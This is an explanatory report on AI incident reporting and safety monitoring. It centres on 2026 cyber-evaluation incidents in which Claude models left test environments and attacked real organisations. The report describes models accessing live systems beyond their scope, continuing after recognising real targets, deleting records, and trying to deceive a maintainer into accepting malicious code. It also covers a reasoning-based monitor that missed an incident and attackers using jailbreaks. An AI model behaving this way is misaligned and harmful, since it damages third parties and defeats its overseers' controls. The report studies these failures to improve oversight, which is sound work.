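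A shared trace would also require all the companies to agree on a format and on who may ask for what. The courier has little reason to take part, since it has no contract with the others and gains nothing from a correct refund. Agents can also act on outside systems without any such agreement, as they did on real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

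## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, developers usually test how well it can carry out cyberattacks, so that they know which safeguards to add. Anthropic gets some of these tests from Irregular, a security company that builds simulated computer networks. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on the simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 2026, several Claude models looked for the data outside the simulation and broke into the systems of real organisations.

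Anthropic and Irregular divided control much as the developer and the bank do. Anthropic had the model and wrote its instructions, and Irregular ran the environment the model worked in.

### The record

Anthropic first described the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Irregular's environment did have internet access, but neither company knew this.

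On 21 July OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. The report led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, Anthropic found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to live systems. These systems belonged to three organisations and included a database with several hundred rows of real data.

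Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Detection had therefore taken at least twelve weeks, and passing on the findings took three days.

The July review was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident from January 2026, which brings the total to seven runs. It also reports that Claude deleted records in one of the original three incidents, which the July account omits. The July review relied on a search by AI agents that missed a set of transcripts staff found in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points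 out that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale.

### The check that would have prevented the harm

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew | What it wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model, its safeguards and the prompt | The usual cyber safeguards were off, and the prompt ruled out internet access | The environment had no internet access |
| Irregular | The scenarios, the fictional company names and the network | How it had built the environment and where the simulated targets were | Models could not get online, and a fictional company had no real namesake |
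| Affected organisations | Their own systems | Nothing about the tests | In at least two cases, that nobody had broken in |

The crucial fact was that Anthropic's prompt did not match Irregular's network. Nobody had noticed the mismatch, whereas the developer in the bank example already had the 4% error rate in its files. Either company could have found the mismatch by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the tests began.

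That check would have needed to cover every route out of the test network. In one incident, Claude got online through the machines it was supposed to attack, so a test only from its starting point might well have found nothing wrong. Irregular was better placed to run the check because it had built the network, but Anthropic could have refused to start until it saw the result.

A message would have helped only if it had led someone to check the network. If Anthropic had sent Irregular the prompt and asked whether the sentence about internet access was true, an engineer who inspected the network would have corrected the sentence, but one who shared the general assumption would have said yes.

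Other precautions would have prevented less. Irregular normally checks that its fictional names don't belong to real companies or websites, but it missed a little-known website, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A better search might have prevented the four Claude runs that attacked that site, but not the others.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have failed too. The trouble occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, so someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Irregular adds that it usually started after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security software also helps little here, because it flags the attacks that the model is supposed to make.

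The two companies disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Irregular is right, withdrawing that scenario removed the immediate danger, but if Anthropic is right, the problem lay more generally in how Irregular connected its environments. Irregular published its account in August, before it had finished its audit. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved as well as Anthropic's models.

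### Anthropic's change of mind

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, in which the model itself does not act as its developers intended. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so Claude had arguably been reasonable in treating real systems as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had also stopped once it recognised that its target was real. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, which the same account reported and which is evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

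In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. It had based the claim on the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, and now thought this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It also described the models as reckless, meaning that they kept trying to complete the task even when this could cause harm.

The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this for only about 1% of its actions.

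The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

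The newest model's decision to stop also became less reassuring when the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Part of the problem was that the environment had automatically shut down the intended target after 24 hours, which left the model with an impossible task. When the researchers gave the model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing the target.

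These percentages are rough, because the replays began partway through a run and AI models graded many of the results. They still make the July explanation look incomplete. A sealed network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still believes, but correcting its information partway through a run would not reliably have stopped Claude.

Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier system cards. Irregular could therefore have known that Claude sometimes behaved recklessly, but not how far it would go, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that. In later simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

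### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking partners to adopt new practices. These apply to organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards, not to ordinary customers. Each practice provides information that somebody lacked during the earlier tests:

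| Practice | Information it provides | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before every evaluation | Whether the environment has an unintended route to the internet | The partner, to close the route before starting |
| Let the model try to escape first, under close supervision | Where the environment is weak | The partner, to repair it |
| Confirm that the task has a solution | Whether the model is likely to run out of permitted options | The partner, to fix the task |
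| State the scope in every prompt | Which targets, actions and networks the model may use | The model and the monitoring software |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live | Whether a run has gone beyond its scope | The software, to end the run, and a person, to investigate |

Anthropic also wants partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake and neither company has noticed, the description is false but the instruction still applies.

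Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of the scope immediately before its next action, but in 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. The affected runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a limit stated only at the start might have little influence by the end. However, the researchers gave their reminders after Mythos 5 had begun to misbehave, so a limit stated at the start might work better than these figures suggest.

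Live monitoring could catch behaviour that the instructions fail to prevent. Anthropic found that its new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it treated the internet as simulated. A monitor that also checks network traffic has evidence that does not depend on the model's account.

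Most of this information stays with the partner. Anthropic promises to work with partners on tests that need internet access, but the published practices do not otherwise require partners to send Anthropic the results of their checks, or require Anthropic to warn partners about a new model's tendencies. Irregular's plans would fill part of that gap. It intends to document the set-up and assumptions of each exercise with its customers, and wants companies to agree in advance how to share transcripts after an incident. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because people constantly register new websites.

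Anthropic has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. Their agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

METR did publish a narrower review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's, so METR should learn more under it. METR also runs its own tests, and in August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence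 of agents hacking third parties during them (METR, 2026).

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, but without the same misunderstanding. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of cyber exercises with seven models, all in AISI's own research environment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so the models could download tools and work under realistic conditions, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

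In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected Mythos 5 runs out of 43. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

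A mistaken belief that the people were simulated might explain this behaviour, but a mistaken belief about the internet connection cannot. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 stood out. This supports Anthropic's later view that the false statement in the model's prompt was only part of the problem.

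AISI made mistakes too. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope, although the same behaviour appeared in runs with correct instructions. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a reason each time it allows internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

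AISI noticed the problem much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular had. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI could do this because it watched the network and controlled the tests. It was also lucky, because it had not designed that monitoring to supervise agents, and only some of the agents' actions produced suspicious traffic.

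The dates show another gap, between Anthropic and its outside testers. Anthropic had identified the Mythos 5 intrusion by 24 July, a day before the same model began to misbehave at AISI. Its July account, published two days after AISI had stopped its runs, mentions notices to Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July but none to other testers. An earlier warning might have led AISI to restrict internet access or watch the runs more closely. But if Anthropic had blamed a false prompt and an accidental connection, as it did in the July account, AISI could reasonably have concluded that the warning did not apply to tests with deliberate internet access.

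## Incident reports from deployers to developers and regulators

A warning from Anthropic to AISI would have gone from a developer to another organization running its model. But in ordinary commercial use, a deployer's staff are often the first to notice a fault, and the information has to reach the developer before other deployers can benefit from it.

### From a claims handler to the developer and back

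Suppose the bank has instructed its claims assistant to leave any refund above £300 to a person. A handler finds that the assistant has already refunded £450. The handler could reverse the payment without reporting it, and nobody else would learn of the mistake. If the handler reports it, the bank's technical staff check that nobody has changed the limit, then write to the integrator. The integrator finds the request in its logs, sees which version of the model answered it and tests whether its own instructions caused the mistake. If they did not, it sends the case to the developer.

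The developer can then give the same input to the same version a thousand times. If the model ignores the limit in 40 of those attempts, the developer has confirmed the fault and can vary the input until it finds that length is the cause. While working on a repair, the developer can tell other integrators that this version sometimes ignores limits in very long files, and they can tell their customers.

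All this depends on how detailed the report is. "The assistant refunded too much" could describe a fault in the model, the instructions, the connector or the bank's settings.

| Item | In the bank's case | What the developer can do with it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated version that answered | Test the same model | Integrator |
| Configuration | Standing instructions, settings, access route | Rule out causes outside the model | Integrator |
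| Inputs | The case file, or at least its length and structure | Reproduce the fault and find its cause | Bank and integrator |
| Permissions | Refunds up to £300 without a signature | Judge how much harm the fault can do | Bank |
| Outcome | £450 paid, later recovered | Decide how urgent the repair is | Bank |
| Number of runs | One known case in 1,000 | Estimate how common the fault is | Bank |

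The integrator therefore has to add to the bank's report before forwarding it. Even then, some details may be missing. Schnurr points out that a company using a model through an API typically has no access to the supplier's logs, which might show, for instance, that the request went to a faulty server. A customer whose supplier conceals the underlying model, as Cursor's did at first, cannot name the version.

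The inputs are the hardest item to share because they are confidential. The bank could replace the customers' letters with invented text of the same length and run the case again. If the fault recurs, the bank can send the developer the invented file without exposing any customer's information. If the fault disappears, something the bank removed probably caused it, and the developer will need to see more of the original.

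### Why one deployer's reports are not enough

Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, and 100 deployers each run the model 1,000 times a month. Each deployer averages 0.1 cases a month, so it has about a 10% chance of having any in a given month. Together the deployers average ten cases a month. If they notice and report only 10% of those cases, they file one report a month on average.

A single odd result proves little, so suppose someone investigates after three similar reports:

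| Who collects the reports | Expected reports a month | Average wait for the third | Cases at all deployers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployer, which notices every case | 0.1 | 30 months | 300 |
| One shared recipient, all cases reported | 10 | 9 days | 3 |
| One shared recipient, 10% reported | 1 | 3 months | 30 |
| One of five separate recipients, 10% reported | 0.2 | 15 months | 150 |

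A shared recipient still finds the fault ten times sooner with 90% of cases missing than a deployer that notices every case but works alone. Dividing the reports among five recipients loses much of that advantage. The calculation also assumes the recipient can tell that the three reports describe the same fault, which would be much easier if each report included the model version and file length.

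### Who must report, and what they can see

The EU and some American states now require incident reports, but only for severe events. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised many of these terms as vague. The Act does not define an "incident" that is not serious, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), and it does not require anyone to report one.

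| Rule | Who must act | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Can that party see the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Integrator first, then importer or distributor and authorities | Serious incident | Immediately | Yes, if it recognises that the AI was involved |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Integrator of a high-risk system | Its own monitoring system | Continuous | None | Only through data from deployers and other sources |
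| AI Act, Article 73 | Integrator of a high-risk system | National authority where the incident occurred | Serious incident with a likely causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Seldom, unless the deployer reports it |
| Code of Practice | Developer of a model with systemic risk that has signed the code | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Seldom, if it happens at a customer |
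| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Often inside the company, seldom at a customer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | As in California |

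Only Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act places the reporting duty on the deployer, the party most likely to see the harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system and inform the integrator and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk. If the deployer can't reach the integrator after a serious incident, it must take over the integrator's reporting duty. The Commission's draft guidance treats an integrator as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

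The integrator's deadline also depends on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the bank in the example spent 12 days on its own inquiries before writing to the integrator, the integrator might have only three days left. To meet the deadline, it may first file an incomplete report. It must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause.

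The two duties start at different times because the Omnibus postponed Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far Article 73 binds anyone yet. On a literal reading, integrators could be required to report incidents more than a year before their customers are.

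Article 72 is supposed to provide a steadier flow of information by requiring integrators to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a template for their monitoring plans. The amended text, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template.

Under the Code of Practice, the deadline for reporting an incident starts to run only when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that hears nothing from its customers misses no deadline. To reduce this problem, the code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), requires signatories to check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell integrators and users about any direct channels for reports.

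The code also calls for much of what a developer would need to diagnose a fault. A full report covers the model, the chain of events, the harm, the outputs and inputs involved, and any related pattern, including near misses. The code does not explicitly list the permissions the deployer had granted or the number of runs. The first report can omit the analysis of causes, which must follow within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

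If the bank used a high-risk system, a serious incident could lead the integrator to report to a national authority and the developer to report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the Commission could combine the two reports. A company that makes both the model and the system generally reports only to the AI Office.

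The American laws are narrower. In California, a critical safety incident means, roughly, that a stolen or uncontrolled model injures somebody, a model deceives its developer to escape controls, or catastrophic harm occurs. Harm is catastrophic under the law only if it affects more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers are well placed to notice a theft or deception on their own systems. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Neither law requires a bank to report incidents, although California must provide a way for members of the public to report them.

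The bank's wrong refunds would probably trigger none of these duties. The claims assistant may not be high-risk, and £2,000 a day in mistaken payments is far from a catastrophe. Yet reports could help to find this sort of fault.

The laws also do little to make developers share their findings with other deployers. Article 20 of the AI Act will require an integrator to tell its own customers when it corrects or withdraws a high-risk system that breaks the rules. Article 73 requires the integrator to cooperate with authorities, but Schnurr notes that it doesn't require companies in the supply chain to cooperate with one another. The integrator must rely on its agreement with the developer under Article 25(4) for any help. Schnurr proposes that developers tell integrators about serious incidents in other products that use the same model.

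### Reporting a flaw before it causes harm

A deployer can also report a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone. Software companies have long encouraged this through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a security hole tells the maker privately, allows an agreed time for a repair, and then publishes the details. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, covering flaws in safety and reliability as well as security.

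They propose that people who find flaws use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. A coordination centre would send each report to everyone it concerned, since a flaw found in one company's model often turns up in others. In the claims example, the centre could forward a finding about long files to several developers, whose customers might all have the same problem.

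A flaw report also suits a cautious bank, because the bank need not disclose how much money it has lost. It can report that the model ignores limits in long files and attach a made-up file that demonstrates the flaw.

Parts of this now exist. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test their models in good faith and meet certain conditions, but a bank that finds a flaw in its daily work may not count as an evaluator. Several public databases accept reports from anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) finds that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that industry and government have not committed to them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. In June 2026 Schnurr was still recommending that the industry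 set up a common hub for incidents, so the coordination centre seems to be the least complete part.

### Linking incidents to use

Even a complete collection of incident reports does not show how common a fault is. Someone who has only the reports cannot tell ten cases in 100,000 runs from ten cases in 10 million. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link incident reports with data on which companies and industries use a model and what people do with the resulting applications.

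They suggest starting with a few kinds of data, such as the volume of requests by industry and region, the intended use of each request and how much an application relies on tools. A government that learned of the fault with long files could then look for industries that use the model for financial decisions and warn them. As a precedent from another field, the UK's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law allows it to compel businesses to answer surveys.

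The same paper sets out the difficulties. People expect their conversations to stay private, someone has to pay for the monitoring, and criminals could learn from detailed accounts of misuse. Figures broken down by industry could also show competitors where a company has found customers.

Governments have made more progress on incident reports than on linking them to other data. In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only China and the EU as having adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, and California and New York have since passed their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage, so it tends to miss harms that the press doesn't cover. Data on use are scarcer still. Wan and colleagues found that the use and effects of models after release were among the subjects developers disclosed least about. No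 government appears to have linked the three kinds of data as Stein and colleagues proposed.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Aviation has two kinds of reporting that AI companies could learn from, one of which relies on trust. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The regulator generally does not penalise people for accidental violations if they reported them within ten days, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

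Reporting can also rely on many witnesses. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Such a high rate is possible partly because a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass. A mistaken refund looks like any other payment, so a bank is unlikely to report close to 91% of them.

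*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported, so the 10% in the invented example seems slightly optimistic. Doctors are busy and often can't tell whether a drug or the illness caused a symptom. A claims handler has the same trouble telling a model's error from a colleague's.

Medical device reports follow a route much like the one from bank to developer. If a device may have caused a death, an American hospital must tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must tell the manufacturer within the same period. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to inform the FDA of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA says it receives more than two million device reports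 a year. Unlike the American AI laws, these rules require reports from both the organisation that sees the harm and the one that can change the product.

Medical devices also carry unique identifiers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes an FDA database that links each identifier to a product's name, model and version. An equivalent identifier for AI would have to specify the model, the integrator's product and the date, because any of them can change without the others. It would also have to stay visible when one company builds on another's model and renames it.

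Several features of incident reporting could carry over to AI from other fields: a recipient who does not punish, protection for people who report promptly, identifiers, and duties at both ends of the supply chain. Using statistics to detect faults from reports would carry over less well, because models change so quickly. If a developer releases a new version every three months and a fault takes three months to produce three reports, the developer may already have replaced the version in which people noticed the fault, and investigators will have to check whether the new version has it too.

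A developer who has the exact inputs can often rerun an AI failure a thousand times in an afternoon, which an aircraft maker cannot do with a flight. A single detailed report may therefore be more useful than dozens of vague ones. Agent failures are harder to reproduce, because websites and databases may have changed since the original run.

### Liability, secrecy and overload

The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that fear creating evidence against themselves. Its template for incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For high-risk systems, its draft *Reporting Template* (2025) adds that submitting the form is not a conclusion that its contents are complete or accurate. But a shopkeeper's lawyer could still try to use the facts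 in the report. Aviation offers more protection, because the person who reports escapes an actual penalty.

More protection would also have a drawback, because if reporting always brought immunity, a careless bank could report incidents every month and change nothing. Wei and Heim found that few systems in other industries try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because fines discourage the candour that learning requires. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. For AI, that could mean compulsory reports of serious harm to a regulator, and confidential reports of flaws and near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone.

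Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing reports than to sending them. The developer needs the inputs, but other deployers need only the affected version, the conditions of the failure and a precaution. A coordination centre could circulate that information and keep the bank's name and files to itself. It might have to delay even this limited notice if fraudsters could use it before the repair was ready.

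Whoever receives the reports would have to sort through many irrelevant ones. Suppose each of the 100 deployers in the earlier example also sends one complaint a month that has nothing to do with the fault. The recipient then gets about 100 irrelevant reports for every relevant one. At half an hour each, it would spend about 150 hours on irrelevant reports before it had the three relevant ones it needed. A longer form would make sorting easier but would discourage busy claims handlers from reporting. The integrator's software could fill in the version, configuration and file length automatically, so the handler would only have to describe what went wrong.

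Regulators would have less time than that, because Article 73 requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, even though it may know little about the model or the bank. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement, subject to the normal budget procedure, but doesn't specify a sum. If regulators are short of staff, it makes sense to send ordinary faults to the developer first, so that regulators can focus on serious harm, companies that do not respond, and faults that appear in several developers' models.

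## Safety monitoring on data the customer keeps

Incident reports start with a person who notices that something is wrong. Software can also look for problems, but it needs the text of earlier requests to recognise a pattern that builds up over several days. Many customers have contracts that stop the developer from keeping that text. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to solve this. By the end of the year, both offered systems in which the developer's software searches text that the customer stores.

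### The dispute over 30 days of text

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026. It affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to accept storage wherever they used the new models. To explain why it needed the text, Anthropic cited espionage campaigns, extortion campaigns and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

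In a risk report that August, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. It still called the rule "essential" for catching sophisticated attacks.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers generally accepted the security argument but had difficulty letting another company store their data. A bank that does so must notify its own customers, change its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some firms also work under rules about who may read privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff were cleared to read such material, but Anthropic's reviewers were not. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data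 Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models.

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It agreed with Anthropic about the problem, which Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, illustrated with someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or which security tools might detect it in a later one. Each question could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they suggest an attack. OpenAI disagreed that the developer's staff needed access to the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers. The rollout began on 22 September, according to Convective's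 *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, 13 days after OpenAI's preview. Competition may have hurried the announcement, but it cannot explain the whole design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group that includes the largest American banks had spent months working on it with Anthropic.

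Until the public beta opened on 23 November, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For up to twelve weeks, some customers could use these models without the stored data that Anthropic had called essential in August, though Anthropic could still check their requests one at a time.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule still applies by default, although CX Today's headline suggests that the company abandoned it. In early December Anthropic listed six models that required 30 days of retention, including the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. EFS lets eligible organisations use them without leaving the text with Anthropic.

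### Following one attack through the two systems

Suppose someone steals an API key from an employee of the bank and uses it to prepare an attack on another company, asking the first of Houze's two questions on a Monday and the second on a Wednesday.

A classifier on the developer's servers checks Monday's question and finds nothing alarming, and the model answers. Under either system, a copy of the question and answer can then go to storage that the bank controls. With EFS, that storage might be the bank's existing account at Amazon or Google, under the bank's own encryption keys and access rules. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

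After Wednesday's question, the developer's detector compares the stored conversations and detects the pattern. The two systems differ in what happens next. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records, and may share text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

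Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer. EFS creates a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor responses, and the bank's security staff collect it from their own storage or through an API. They look up the conversations, find that the employee was on holiday, and cancel the key. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether it also receives a signal, or what it would do if the bank ignored the case.

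| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on some platforms | With the customer; in another version, with OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, or eligible customers that choose to | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer, if it chooses this |
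| What the detector reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the developer's staff see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity of the alert | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who investigates | A small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | OpenAI, and the customer within its own systems | The customer |

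The version in which OpenAI stores text on its own servers resembles Anthropic's original rule, except in how it limits human review. OpenAI says that people review the text only if the law requires it, and that it may require this version for particular customers and models after written notice. For at least some interfaces, OpenAI keeps flagged requests and a sample of the others. Keeping only a sample could make patterns harder to find. If an attack took ten harmless-looking steps and OpenAI kept one unflagged request in ten, it would have, on average, one of the ten steps.

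Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its rolling window, so customers cannot tell how far apart an attacker would have to space the steps of an attack to escape detection.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and transfers. Customers under EFS also can't send requests in batches for later processing. If they use their own encryption keys with the most capable models, they lose structured outputs, a feature that forces the model's answers and tool requests into a fixed format. The claims assistant's integrator would then have to write its own check that each refund request had an amount and an account number in the right place.

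### What the encryption keys protect

A customer's encryption key protects the stored copy of a conversation but not the text the model is processing, because the model needs unencrypted text, and the detector presumably does too. The promise that nobody at the developer will look at the conversation therefore depends on how the developer has built and secured the computers that run the model and the detector.

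Hardware can make it difficult for staff to look at customer data, in addition to any contract that forbids it. Tetali, who leads work on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, describes this approach in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a machine that even the machine's operator cannot ordinarily inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali argues that such tools give stronger guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

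Attackers change their methods, so the developer has to keep updating the detector. A bank that has checked that one version sends out only a category and a severity has to check each new version too. Incidents are also hard to investigate, because engineers can't read the text even when the detector breaks. Ordinary privacy controls slowed Anthropic's engineers in a similar way in 2025.

### Ten dangerous requests in 10 million

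Whoever investigates the alerts has to deal with the false ones. Suppose customers send 10 million requests in a month and ten of them are dangerous. The detector catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. (These figures are invented, and neither company's announcement gives error rates.) On average, the detector produces:

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alerts

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts

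Only about one alert in 1,000 is correct, even though the detector looks excellent on paper. At ten minutes per alert, investigating them all takes almost 1,670 hours, or full-time work for about twelve people.

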